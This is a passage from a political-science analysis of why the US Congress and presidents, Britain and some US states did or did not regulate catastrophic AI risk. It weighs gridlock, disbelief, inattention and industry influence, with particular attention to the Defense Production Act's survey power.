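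Baker also argued that if officials were serious about tracking AI research, they should test the law's limits and address the legal and political problems before an emergency. Baker wanted Congress and the public to decide how far the government should inquire into private AI research and what safeguards companies should have. If people found the power too broad, Baker thought amending the Act would be better than fighting over it in court.

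The brief was mainly about traditional national security concerns, including secure chip supplies and the danger that another country might achieve a decisive breakthrough first. Baker did not propose making American companies report whether their own models could escape control or help terrorists. The brief shows that the power was available and that a specialist had publicly connected it to AI, but not that anyone had asked officials to use it against catastrophic risk.

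Both Trump and Biden had invoked the Act during the pandemic to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. Its survey power attracted less attention. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on its survey regulations in 2015, it received two.

It is less certain how useful a survey would have been in 2021. By the approximation above, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about 1/300 of the threshold Biden later chose. Officials would have needed a much lower threshold, and developers would have had few results to report from tests for dangerous abilities. But a survey could have shown how quickly companies planned to scale up, which was the information the government most lacked, and given the bureau some practice before the models became more dangerous.

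### The Act's lapse in 2025 and its renewals

Biden imposed the reporting requirement alone, but it depended on Congress continuing to renew the Defense Production Act. Most of the Act has always had an expiration date, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. When Biden signed the order, the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions of the act. Section 705, which gives the government its power to demand answers, is not among them and therefore expires. Section 708, which is permanent, lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggested that AI developers could use such agreements to share safety research or set a common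 pace for larger training runs.

Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and the Act lapsed from October into November. It was the first lapse since a longer one in 1990 and 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 report on the modernization bill. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status until Congress acted, although they could arguably place new orders under some existing ones.

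If Biden's order and the proposed rule had still been in force, companies could have argued that the lapse ended the government's authority to demand the quarterly notifications due on October 15, 2025. The exception that Haynes Boone described protects work under existing contracts, not reporting requirements.

Congress has since extended the Act three times, never for as long as a year.

| When the extension became law | New expiration date | Law that contained it |
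|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 | The spending law that ended that autumn's government shutdown |
| December 2025 | September 30, 2026 | The annual defense bill |
| September 2026 | December 11, 2026 | A temporary spending law |

The defense bill included the second extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The third was a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) that replaced one date with another. The Senate passed the spending law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Those votes are weak evidence of support for the Act, since members were voting on money for the whole government.

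The Trump administration has continued to use the Act heavily. On October 8, 2026, it announced plans to spend up to $150 million on oil refineries under Title III, which funds industrial capacity (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Presidents of both parties have found the law useful, which makes a permanent lapse unlikely. Short lapses are a greater danger for a reporting system, because a company could start a large training run during one.

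The DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and stop presidents from using Section 705 to collect sensitive personal data. It would create a subcommittee of federal officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect the national defense.

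None of this would bring back the AI reports by itself. A president could do that with a new order, or the Commerce Department could send another survey under the power it already has. As of December 5, 2026, that power was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed it again.

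## Gridlock, disbelief and inattention tested against the cases

Congress fails to act on most contested issues, so gridlock is the natural first explanation for the lack of a US law on catastrophic AI risk. Gridlock is also the explanation with the best-developed theory.

### The case for gridlock

Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that a bill usually needs enough votes to end a filibuster or, if the president objects, to override a veto, rather than just a simple majority. Gridlock is therefore normal even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and the bills that pass usually have large bipartisan majorities.

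In a simplified example, each of the 100 senators has an ideal level of strictness for a frontier AI rule, from 0 (no rule, as under current law) to 100 (full licensing), and votes for whichever option is closer to that ideal. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so the decisive senator is the 41st most reluctant. If that senator's ideal is 10, they will support any rule weaker than 20, because it is closer to 10 than no rule is. A bill at 50 will fail even if 59 senators want it.

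But sponsors who cannot get 50 in this example can still get almost 20, so the theory predicts a weak law rather than no law. Congress would pass nothing only if the decisive senator wanted no rule at all, or if something outside the theory got in the way, such as a committee chair or a shortage of floor time. The Cantwell–Young bill required almost nothing of companies, and a few holdouts still stopped it in year-end negotiations. If 41 senators do want no rule, their reasons still need explaining. They may think the danger is imaginary, in which case the filibuster only lets them act on that disbelief.

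Binder found that even favorable conditions do not guarantee action. In 2009 and 2010 Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, and briefly had enough senators to end any filibuster. They passed a great deal but left proposals on global warming, immigration and gun control unresolved. Binder concluded that single-party control helps Congress act, while polarized parties and the need for two chambers to agree make action harder. In 2023 the parties were polarized and each controlled one chamber.

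Presidents can respond to congressional inaction by issuing orders. Howell (2003), in *Power without Persuasion*, points out that a president who does this moves first and acts alone. The order then stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overturns it, which usually takes two-thirds of each chamber. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps this way after attempts in Congress had faltered three years in a row. In 1998 Bill Clinton limited smoking in executive-branch buildings days after the Senate gave up on a major tobacco bill.

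These theories fit 2023 well. Several senators from both parties were worried about frontier AI, a strict law had little chance, and Biden used an old statute to do part of what a new one might have done.

In *Executive orders are not a viable route around political gridlock*, the political scientists Chiou and Rothenberg studied executive orders from 1947 to 2003 and concluded that presidents gain no real additional power from them. If they are right, a president's inaction is weaker evidence against gridlock, because Congress constrains the president as well. But their finding is about executive orders in general, and in this case the Commerce Department sent its survey and companies answered it without a vote in Congress.

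### Powers that presidents left unused

Congress does not appear to have been the only obstacle, because it had already given presidents a power they seem not to have used. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act let the government demand information from AI companies, but Obama, Trump and Biden are not known to have used it before 2023 to ask developers about dangerous models. The Commerce Department's last known study of the AI industry dated from 1994.

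Howell's book deals with what a president can do, which depends on Congress and the courts, and not with what a president chooses to do. Gridlock affects what a president can do, but leaving the survey power unused was a choice, and the balance of votes in Congress doesn't explain it.

The best objection is that a president may hesitate to stretch an old statute without political support. Baker, who recommended using Section 705 on AI in 2021, noted that some people saw the Act as a way to "nationalize" industry. There is also experimental evidence that acting alone is unpopular. In *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict, and Public Evaluations of Direct Presidential Action*, Reeves and Rogowski (2020) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read short accounts of a president whose proposals on immigration, health care and sanctions had failed in Congress. For each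 issue, some read that policy stayed the same and others that the president had acted alone.

On all three issues, people rated the president lower for going ahead. Opponents of the policy reacted most strongly, but even supporters generally preferred a president who accepted defeat. A president might therefore hold back on AI even if the legal basis were sound and Congress would not act.

This objection applies to a permanent, well-publicized reporting system, but hardly to a confidential questionnaire sent to a few laboratories. The experiment's participants judged large public changes, such as letting some undocumented immigrants become citizens, whereas few voters would have heard of a Commerce Department survey.

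Presidents can also act through memoranda and other directives that are less visible than executive orders. Kaufman and Rogowski's *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism* analyzes 33,921 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020. It finds that when the other party controlled Congress, presidents issued fewer executive orders but more of these less visible directives, and more directives in total. A president who wanted to avoid a fight over AI could have done the same. The Commerce Department needed no new directive, because it already had the survey power.

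Biden did the opposite. While Republicans controlled the House, he chose the most visible type of directive and signed it in public. A single order doesn't disprove a pattern found across tens of thousands of directives, but it suggests that the White House wanted credit for acting on AI and was not trying to avoid Congress's notice.

The failure to send a survey is easier to excuse in the earlier years, because a survey in 2016 would have found no general-purpose model that could do much harm. By 2021 OpenAI had released GPT-3 and a specialist had publicly recommended using the survey power. The lack of a survey in 2021 and 2022 is therefore the stronger evidence against gridlock as the explanation.

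Hesitation can be the explanation only if someone also considered using Section 705 against catastrophic AI risk. If nobody did, the cause was inattention. The public record from those years does not show officials proposing this use and then deciding that it was too risky.

### What Congress managed to pass

Before 2023 Congress created a national AI research program, asked for voluntary standards and ordered a study of global catastrophic risk. These laws are consistent with all three explanations. They cost companies little and mostly passed as parts of larger bills, as one would expect under gridlock. They also dealt with subjects already on the agenda, as one would expect if officials were ignoring or dismissing other subjects.

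The small steps on catastrophic AI risk that Congress did not take are more informative. It could have added AI to the list of threats in the 2022 catastrophic-risk act, told NIST to study loss of control, or asked for a yearly briefing on the largest training runs. None of these would have been harder to pass than the measures it did pass. In 2020 it had told an advisory committee to report on progress toward general AI, apparently without opposition.

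Gridlock also depends on how urgent an issue seems. Binder counted 35 salient issues in the Congress of 2001 and 2002, eight of which arose directly from the September 11 attacks. Congress and the president acted on all eight, though they left 34 percent of the full list unresolved. From 1947 to 2012, deadlock averaged about 54 percent on issues that the *New York Times* mentioned in a single editorial and 43 percent on those it mentioned five or more times. Binder suggested that the minor issues had few champions in Congress, which would mean that some of the measured gridlock is lack of interest.

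Gridlock remains a possible explanation for the lack of binding duties on developers, because politically easy laws do not show that a difficult one could have passed. But gridlock does not explain why Congress did not take the easy options either.

The comparison with September 11 has a different weakness, because the attacks had already happened and an AI catastrophe was a forecast. Congress does sometimes act on forecasts, as it did in 2005 when it approved billions of dollars to prepare for a flu pandemic that had not begun. But health officials were warning about a known virus, and the country had been through flu pandemics before. People who worried about AI could cite nothing comparable.

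### The missing bills

Members of Congress often introduce bills they know will fail, whether to publicize a problem, please supporters, establish themselves on a subject or have a text ready for later. They introduced at least 75 AI bills in 2021 and 2022, but none is known to address catastrophic risk from AI. The prospect of failure cannot easily explain the apparent lack of such bills.

*From Proposals to Enactment* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the United States has plenty of AI safety proposals but too little action on them. This is a fair description of 2026, but it has little support for the years before 2023 because the paper's figures combine those years with later ones.

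The most serious objection is that people drop ideas they expect to fail before anyone else sees them. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) discussed this in *Decisions and Nondecisions* as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may get every one passed while having very little power. Congressional staff who draft only what a committee chair might accept could likewise leave no record of what worries them.

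They also gave an example of people keeping quiet, from a study of a small town that its researchers called Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, knowing that the town's leaders held rural values, that few of those leaders were professionals, and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. A historian reading only the town's decisions would have concluded that the administrators were content.

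Something similar may have happened in Congress, but the timing suggests it wasn't the main explanation. AI regulation had better prospects in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, than in 2023, when Republicans took over the House. If fear of failure had kept members from introducing bills on catastrophic risk, there should have been fewer in 2023, but that was when they began to appear. In April a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. In July Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced one on AI and biological threats. The veto points were all still there, and the difference was that ChatGPT had become widely known.

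The Springdale researchers could also report the hidden grievances because they had studied the people involved. The equivalent evidence for AI would be abandoned drafts from 2016 to 2022, or former staff who remember giving up on the idea. Such evidence would make the objection much stronger for those years.

The explanation that senators held back because they expected to fail is more convincing for 2023 and 2024, when Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their licensing framework into a bill and the four senators behind the roadmap asked for studies. These senators had clearly thought about the risk, so it is reasonable to suspect that they asked for less than they wanted.

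Public inattention also helps explain the earlier silence. A bill with no chance of passing is worth introducing only if people will notice it. Before ChatGPT, few voters or reporters would have noticed an AI bill, and its sponsor might have looked foolish. This inattention, rather than any stage in the lawmaking process, would have discouraged even a member who was worried about AI.

### Britain and the American states

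Gridlock theories predict more action where there are fewer veto points, and Britain has far fewer than the United States. A party with a majority in the House of Commons forms the government and can pass most of its bills. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but usually cannot stop them. The Conservatives won an 80-seat majority in December 2019, yet Britain had no binding rule on catastrophic AI risk before 2023.

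The UK government did pass an AI rule when it saw a threat from foreign investors. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify ministers before taking over certain AI companies. As with the American export controls on chips, the government acted firmly on AI when it had a rival state in mind.

The British government, however, said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", where "non-aligned" means pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. No American policy document of 2020 to 2022 went that far. This complicates the comparison, because simple ignorance cannot explain the British inaction but may explain the American inaction.

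Gridlock does not explain Britain's inaction. The government acknowledged the risk and could pass laws, but still made no rule. In March 2023 ministers proposed to rely on existing regulators and a set of principles, with no new law at first. That October, a week before hosting an international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a year later had not introduced a bill.

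One sentence in a strategy does not prove that ministers cared a great deal. Majority governments also run short of time. The British government first proposed the Online Safety Act in 2019 and passed it only in 2023, and the pandemic took up much of the period between. Ministers could also reasonably have waited for Washington, because most of the leading developers are American, though Google DeepMind is based in London. The British case therefore shows that removing veto points is not enough to produce a rule, but it does not establish what an American government with the same freedom would have done.

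The American states provide a closer comparison. According to the paper *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025. Neither state's legislature has a filibuster like the US Senate's. California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and requires large developers to describe in detail how they will test for dangerous capabilities.

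| | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, with many veto points | No law on frontier AI safety | None by December 5, 2026 |
| Britain, with few | No binding rule | Voluntary testing; no bill introduced by mid-2025 |
| California and New York, with fewer than Congress | No law on frontier AI safety | Laws passed in 2025 |

Before 2023 the number of veto points made no visible difference, since none of these governments had a rule. It seems to have mattered more afterward, because the two states legislated while Congress did not. Even in the states, legislation met obstacles. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the bill that became law required less of companies. Democrats also controlled both states, so party politics may explain part of the difference from Congress.

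### Separating disbelief from inattention

If gridlock explains little before 2023, the remaining question is whether officials had rejected the danger or never properly considered it. Bachrach and Baratz offer a way to tell by distinguishing a decision not to act, which requires somebody to take up the issue first, from a "nondecision", in which an institution's values, rules and power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

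In 2016, Obama White House officials considered the argument about superintelligence, decided not to act on it, and gave their reasons. This was a mild form of official disbelief, since they thought the danger too distant. The Trump memorandum of 2020 and the Biden administration's Blueprint of 2022 fit the idea of a nondecision better, because they discuss other AI harms at length but give no reason for leaving out the danger from superintelligence.

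Critics of the concept of nondecisions object that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers can observe the underlying issue and whatever holds it back. For AI, the issue was visible in warnings from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and ridicule may have been one of the things holding it back. Ted Cruz joked about Skynet but went on to ask a serious question about the risk. Even so, an ambitious official finds it harder to put a subject in a memo when senators introduce it with a joke.

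Disbelief in 2016 may also have led to inattention later. Once a White House council had concluded that the danger was decades away, its successors had little reason to reopen the question. The council expected agencies to watch for milestones, but the main policy documents of 2020 to 2022 contain no reassessment of the 2016 timeline, even though GPT-3 had appeared in the meantime.

Another theory helps to explain why AI rose so quickly on the policy agenda in 2023. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that an issue reaches the agenda when three "streams" come together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions developed inside and outside government, and political conditions. The streams can join only during a "policy window", which is often brief. Joining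 them usually takes a "policy entrepreneur", who puts time and resources into connecting a favored solution with a problem.

Before 2022 all three streams were weak for catastrophic AI risk:

- The problem rested on forecasts and thought experiments, with no event that an official could not ignore.
- The people who worried most asked mainly for research. Baker's proposal to use Section 705 was a solution, but for a different problem.
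- Few voters cared, and no president had made it a priority.

The release of ChatGPT was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense. By the summer of 2023, there were proposals for licensing, testing and reporting, and the heads of leading companies were publicly asking for rules. Jason Matheny and his RAND colleagues, who helped with Biden's executive order on AI, fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs.

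The theory's main weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact, since almost any success can look like an open window in hindsight. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that a review of more than 300 studies using the theory found that researchers shared its vocabulary but often not its definitions. Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT offers one modest check. GPT-3 was a large technical advance in 2020, but the public could not simply log in and use it, and no comparable federal response followed. ChatGPT was a smaller technical step that anyone could try, and federal officials reacted within months. This suggests that officials were responding more to public attention than to the models' abilities, as one would expect if inattention had been the problem.

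### Industry influence and a preference for light rules

Companies might have kept rules off the agenda or watered them down. Bachrach and Baratz's distinction between power, authority and influence is useful here too. People give in to power because they fear a penalty. They accept authority because the reasoning makes sense in light of their own values. They yield to influence without a threat or a good argument, perhaps because they respect the person asking.

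Industry witnesses at the 2016 hearing seem to have relied mostly on their authority. A Microsoft researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI told senators that the danger was not imminent, and a university dean with no AI company to defend broadly agreed. Their reasons were sound at the time. Companies also had no proposed rule to lobby against, so such lobbying cannot explain much of Congress's inaction before 2023.

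Industry influence is a more plausible explanation after that, when the number of organizations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in a year. But the companies disagreed about what they wanted. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing in 2023, while IBM opposed it. The Cantwell–Young bill also failed despite industry backing. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favored slowing down, while Trump and Speaker Johnson told the public that strict federal limits were unnecessary. That disagreement would be hard to explain if AI developers controlled federal policy. Other companies and investors may still have helped the opponents of strict limits, and lobbyists could have had more effect on the details of bills than on whether one passed.

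A deliberate preference for light regulation explains more than gridlock, disbelief or inattention does. Officials who believe a danger is real but think rules would be premature, ineffective or too costly will tend to support research, testing and voluntary promises, which is largely what governments chose. Russell Vought warned agencies against excessive caution in 2020. Schumer made innovation the "North Star" of his framework. The British government took the same approach, though it faced no filibuster.

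This position was still common in 2026. Roll Call reported that Senator Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but wanted the industry to start "a Manhattan Project" on how to regulate itself. He was open to writing some of the results into law afterward. If he voted against strict rules, that would be very weak evidence that he doubted the risk.

A preference for a "light touch" can also be hard to tell apart from disbelief in the risk, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in twenty may both express it. The second person should give a better explanation of why voluntary measures are enough, but officials have seldom done so.

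### How the explanation changed over time

| Evidence | Before 2023 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills on catastrophic AI risk | None known | A few, some from both parties | Many, with supporters divided among them |
| Other AI laws | Research, voluntary standards and a general study of catastrophes | Four, by one count | Includes a binding law on intimate images |
| The president's existing powers | No known AI survey under Section 705 after 1994 | Biden used Section 705 | Trump chose voluntary testing |
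| Officials' own words | Reasons for waiting in 2016, then mostly silence | Concern, with doubts about how likely the danger was | Concern in both parties; open disbelief from Trump and Johnson |

The evidence points mainly to inattention before 2023, and to considered disbelief in the Obama White House. Even without the filibuster, Congress would probably have passed no law on frontier AI in 2021, because nobody had proposed one. If officials had paid more attention, the Commerce Department could have sent its survey that year under existing law. Congress might well have blocked a binding rule if someone had introduced one.

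In 2023 and 2024, gridlock became a cause of congressional inaction. Sponsors had drafted bills, two of which cleared committee, and a few senators were able to stop the one with the broadest support. Disbelief explains less of the inaction in this period. The Romney group wrote that some of AI's risks "could have catastrophic effects" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024).

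Even so, gridlock was only one cause of the inaction in those two years. The strongest proposals reached Congress late or not at all, and experts at the eighth forum disagreed about whether there was much danger. Congress also had only 25 months between the release of ChatGPT and the end of the session to develop a new kind of regulation, so some of what looks like gridlock may have been the normal pace of legislating.

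The period since January 2025 tests a popular version of the gridlock explanation, in which the parties block each other. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and Congress still passed no frontier AI law. This fits Krehbiel's account, because Senate Republicans had 53 seats and needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster. Binder's paper also cites an earlier finding by the political scientist David Mayhew that single-party control had not led to significantly more landmark laws in the decades after the Second World War.

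One-party control may even have made strict rules harder to pass. Biden was likely to sign an AI safety bill, so its sponsors needed 60 senators. Trump opposed strict regulation for much of the period. If he vetoed a bill, its sponsors would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, assuming everyone voted. In the numerical example, the decisive senator would shift from the 41st most reluctant to the 34th, who wants a weaker rule or none.

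Disbelief was part of the obstacle this time. Trump called the danger a hoax, and Johnson, who could keep a bill off the House floor, thought the warnings overstated. Some inattention also remained. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, 2026, although companies had just issued some of their gravest warnings. By then, though, no member could plausibly claim to be unaware of the problem.

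"Gridlock" is also an imperfect label for 2026, because it describes the failure of a measure with substantial support. Many members supported some kind of law, but no single bill had won over enough of them, and more floor time would not have settled their disputes.

Congress also did not prevent Trump from requiring companies to report. Except when the Defense Production Act lapsed in autumn 2025, he had the same survey power that Biden had used. He instead chose a voluntary system for reviewing models and a voluntary agreement with six companies, out of some mixture of doubt about the danger and dislike of regulation.

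The veto points held back supporters of preemption as well as supporters of regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that overriding those laws generally takes an act of Congress. Supporters of preemption therefore needed to clear the same committees and the same 60-vote threshold as supporters of a federal safety law. They had not done so by December 5, 2026, so California and New York kept their frontier AI laws.
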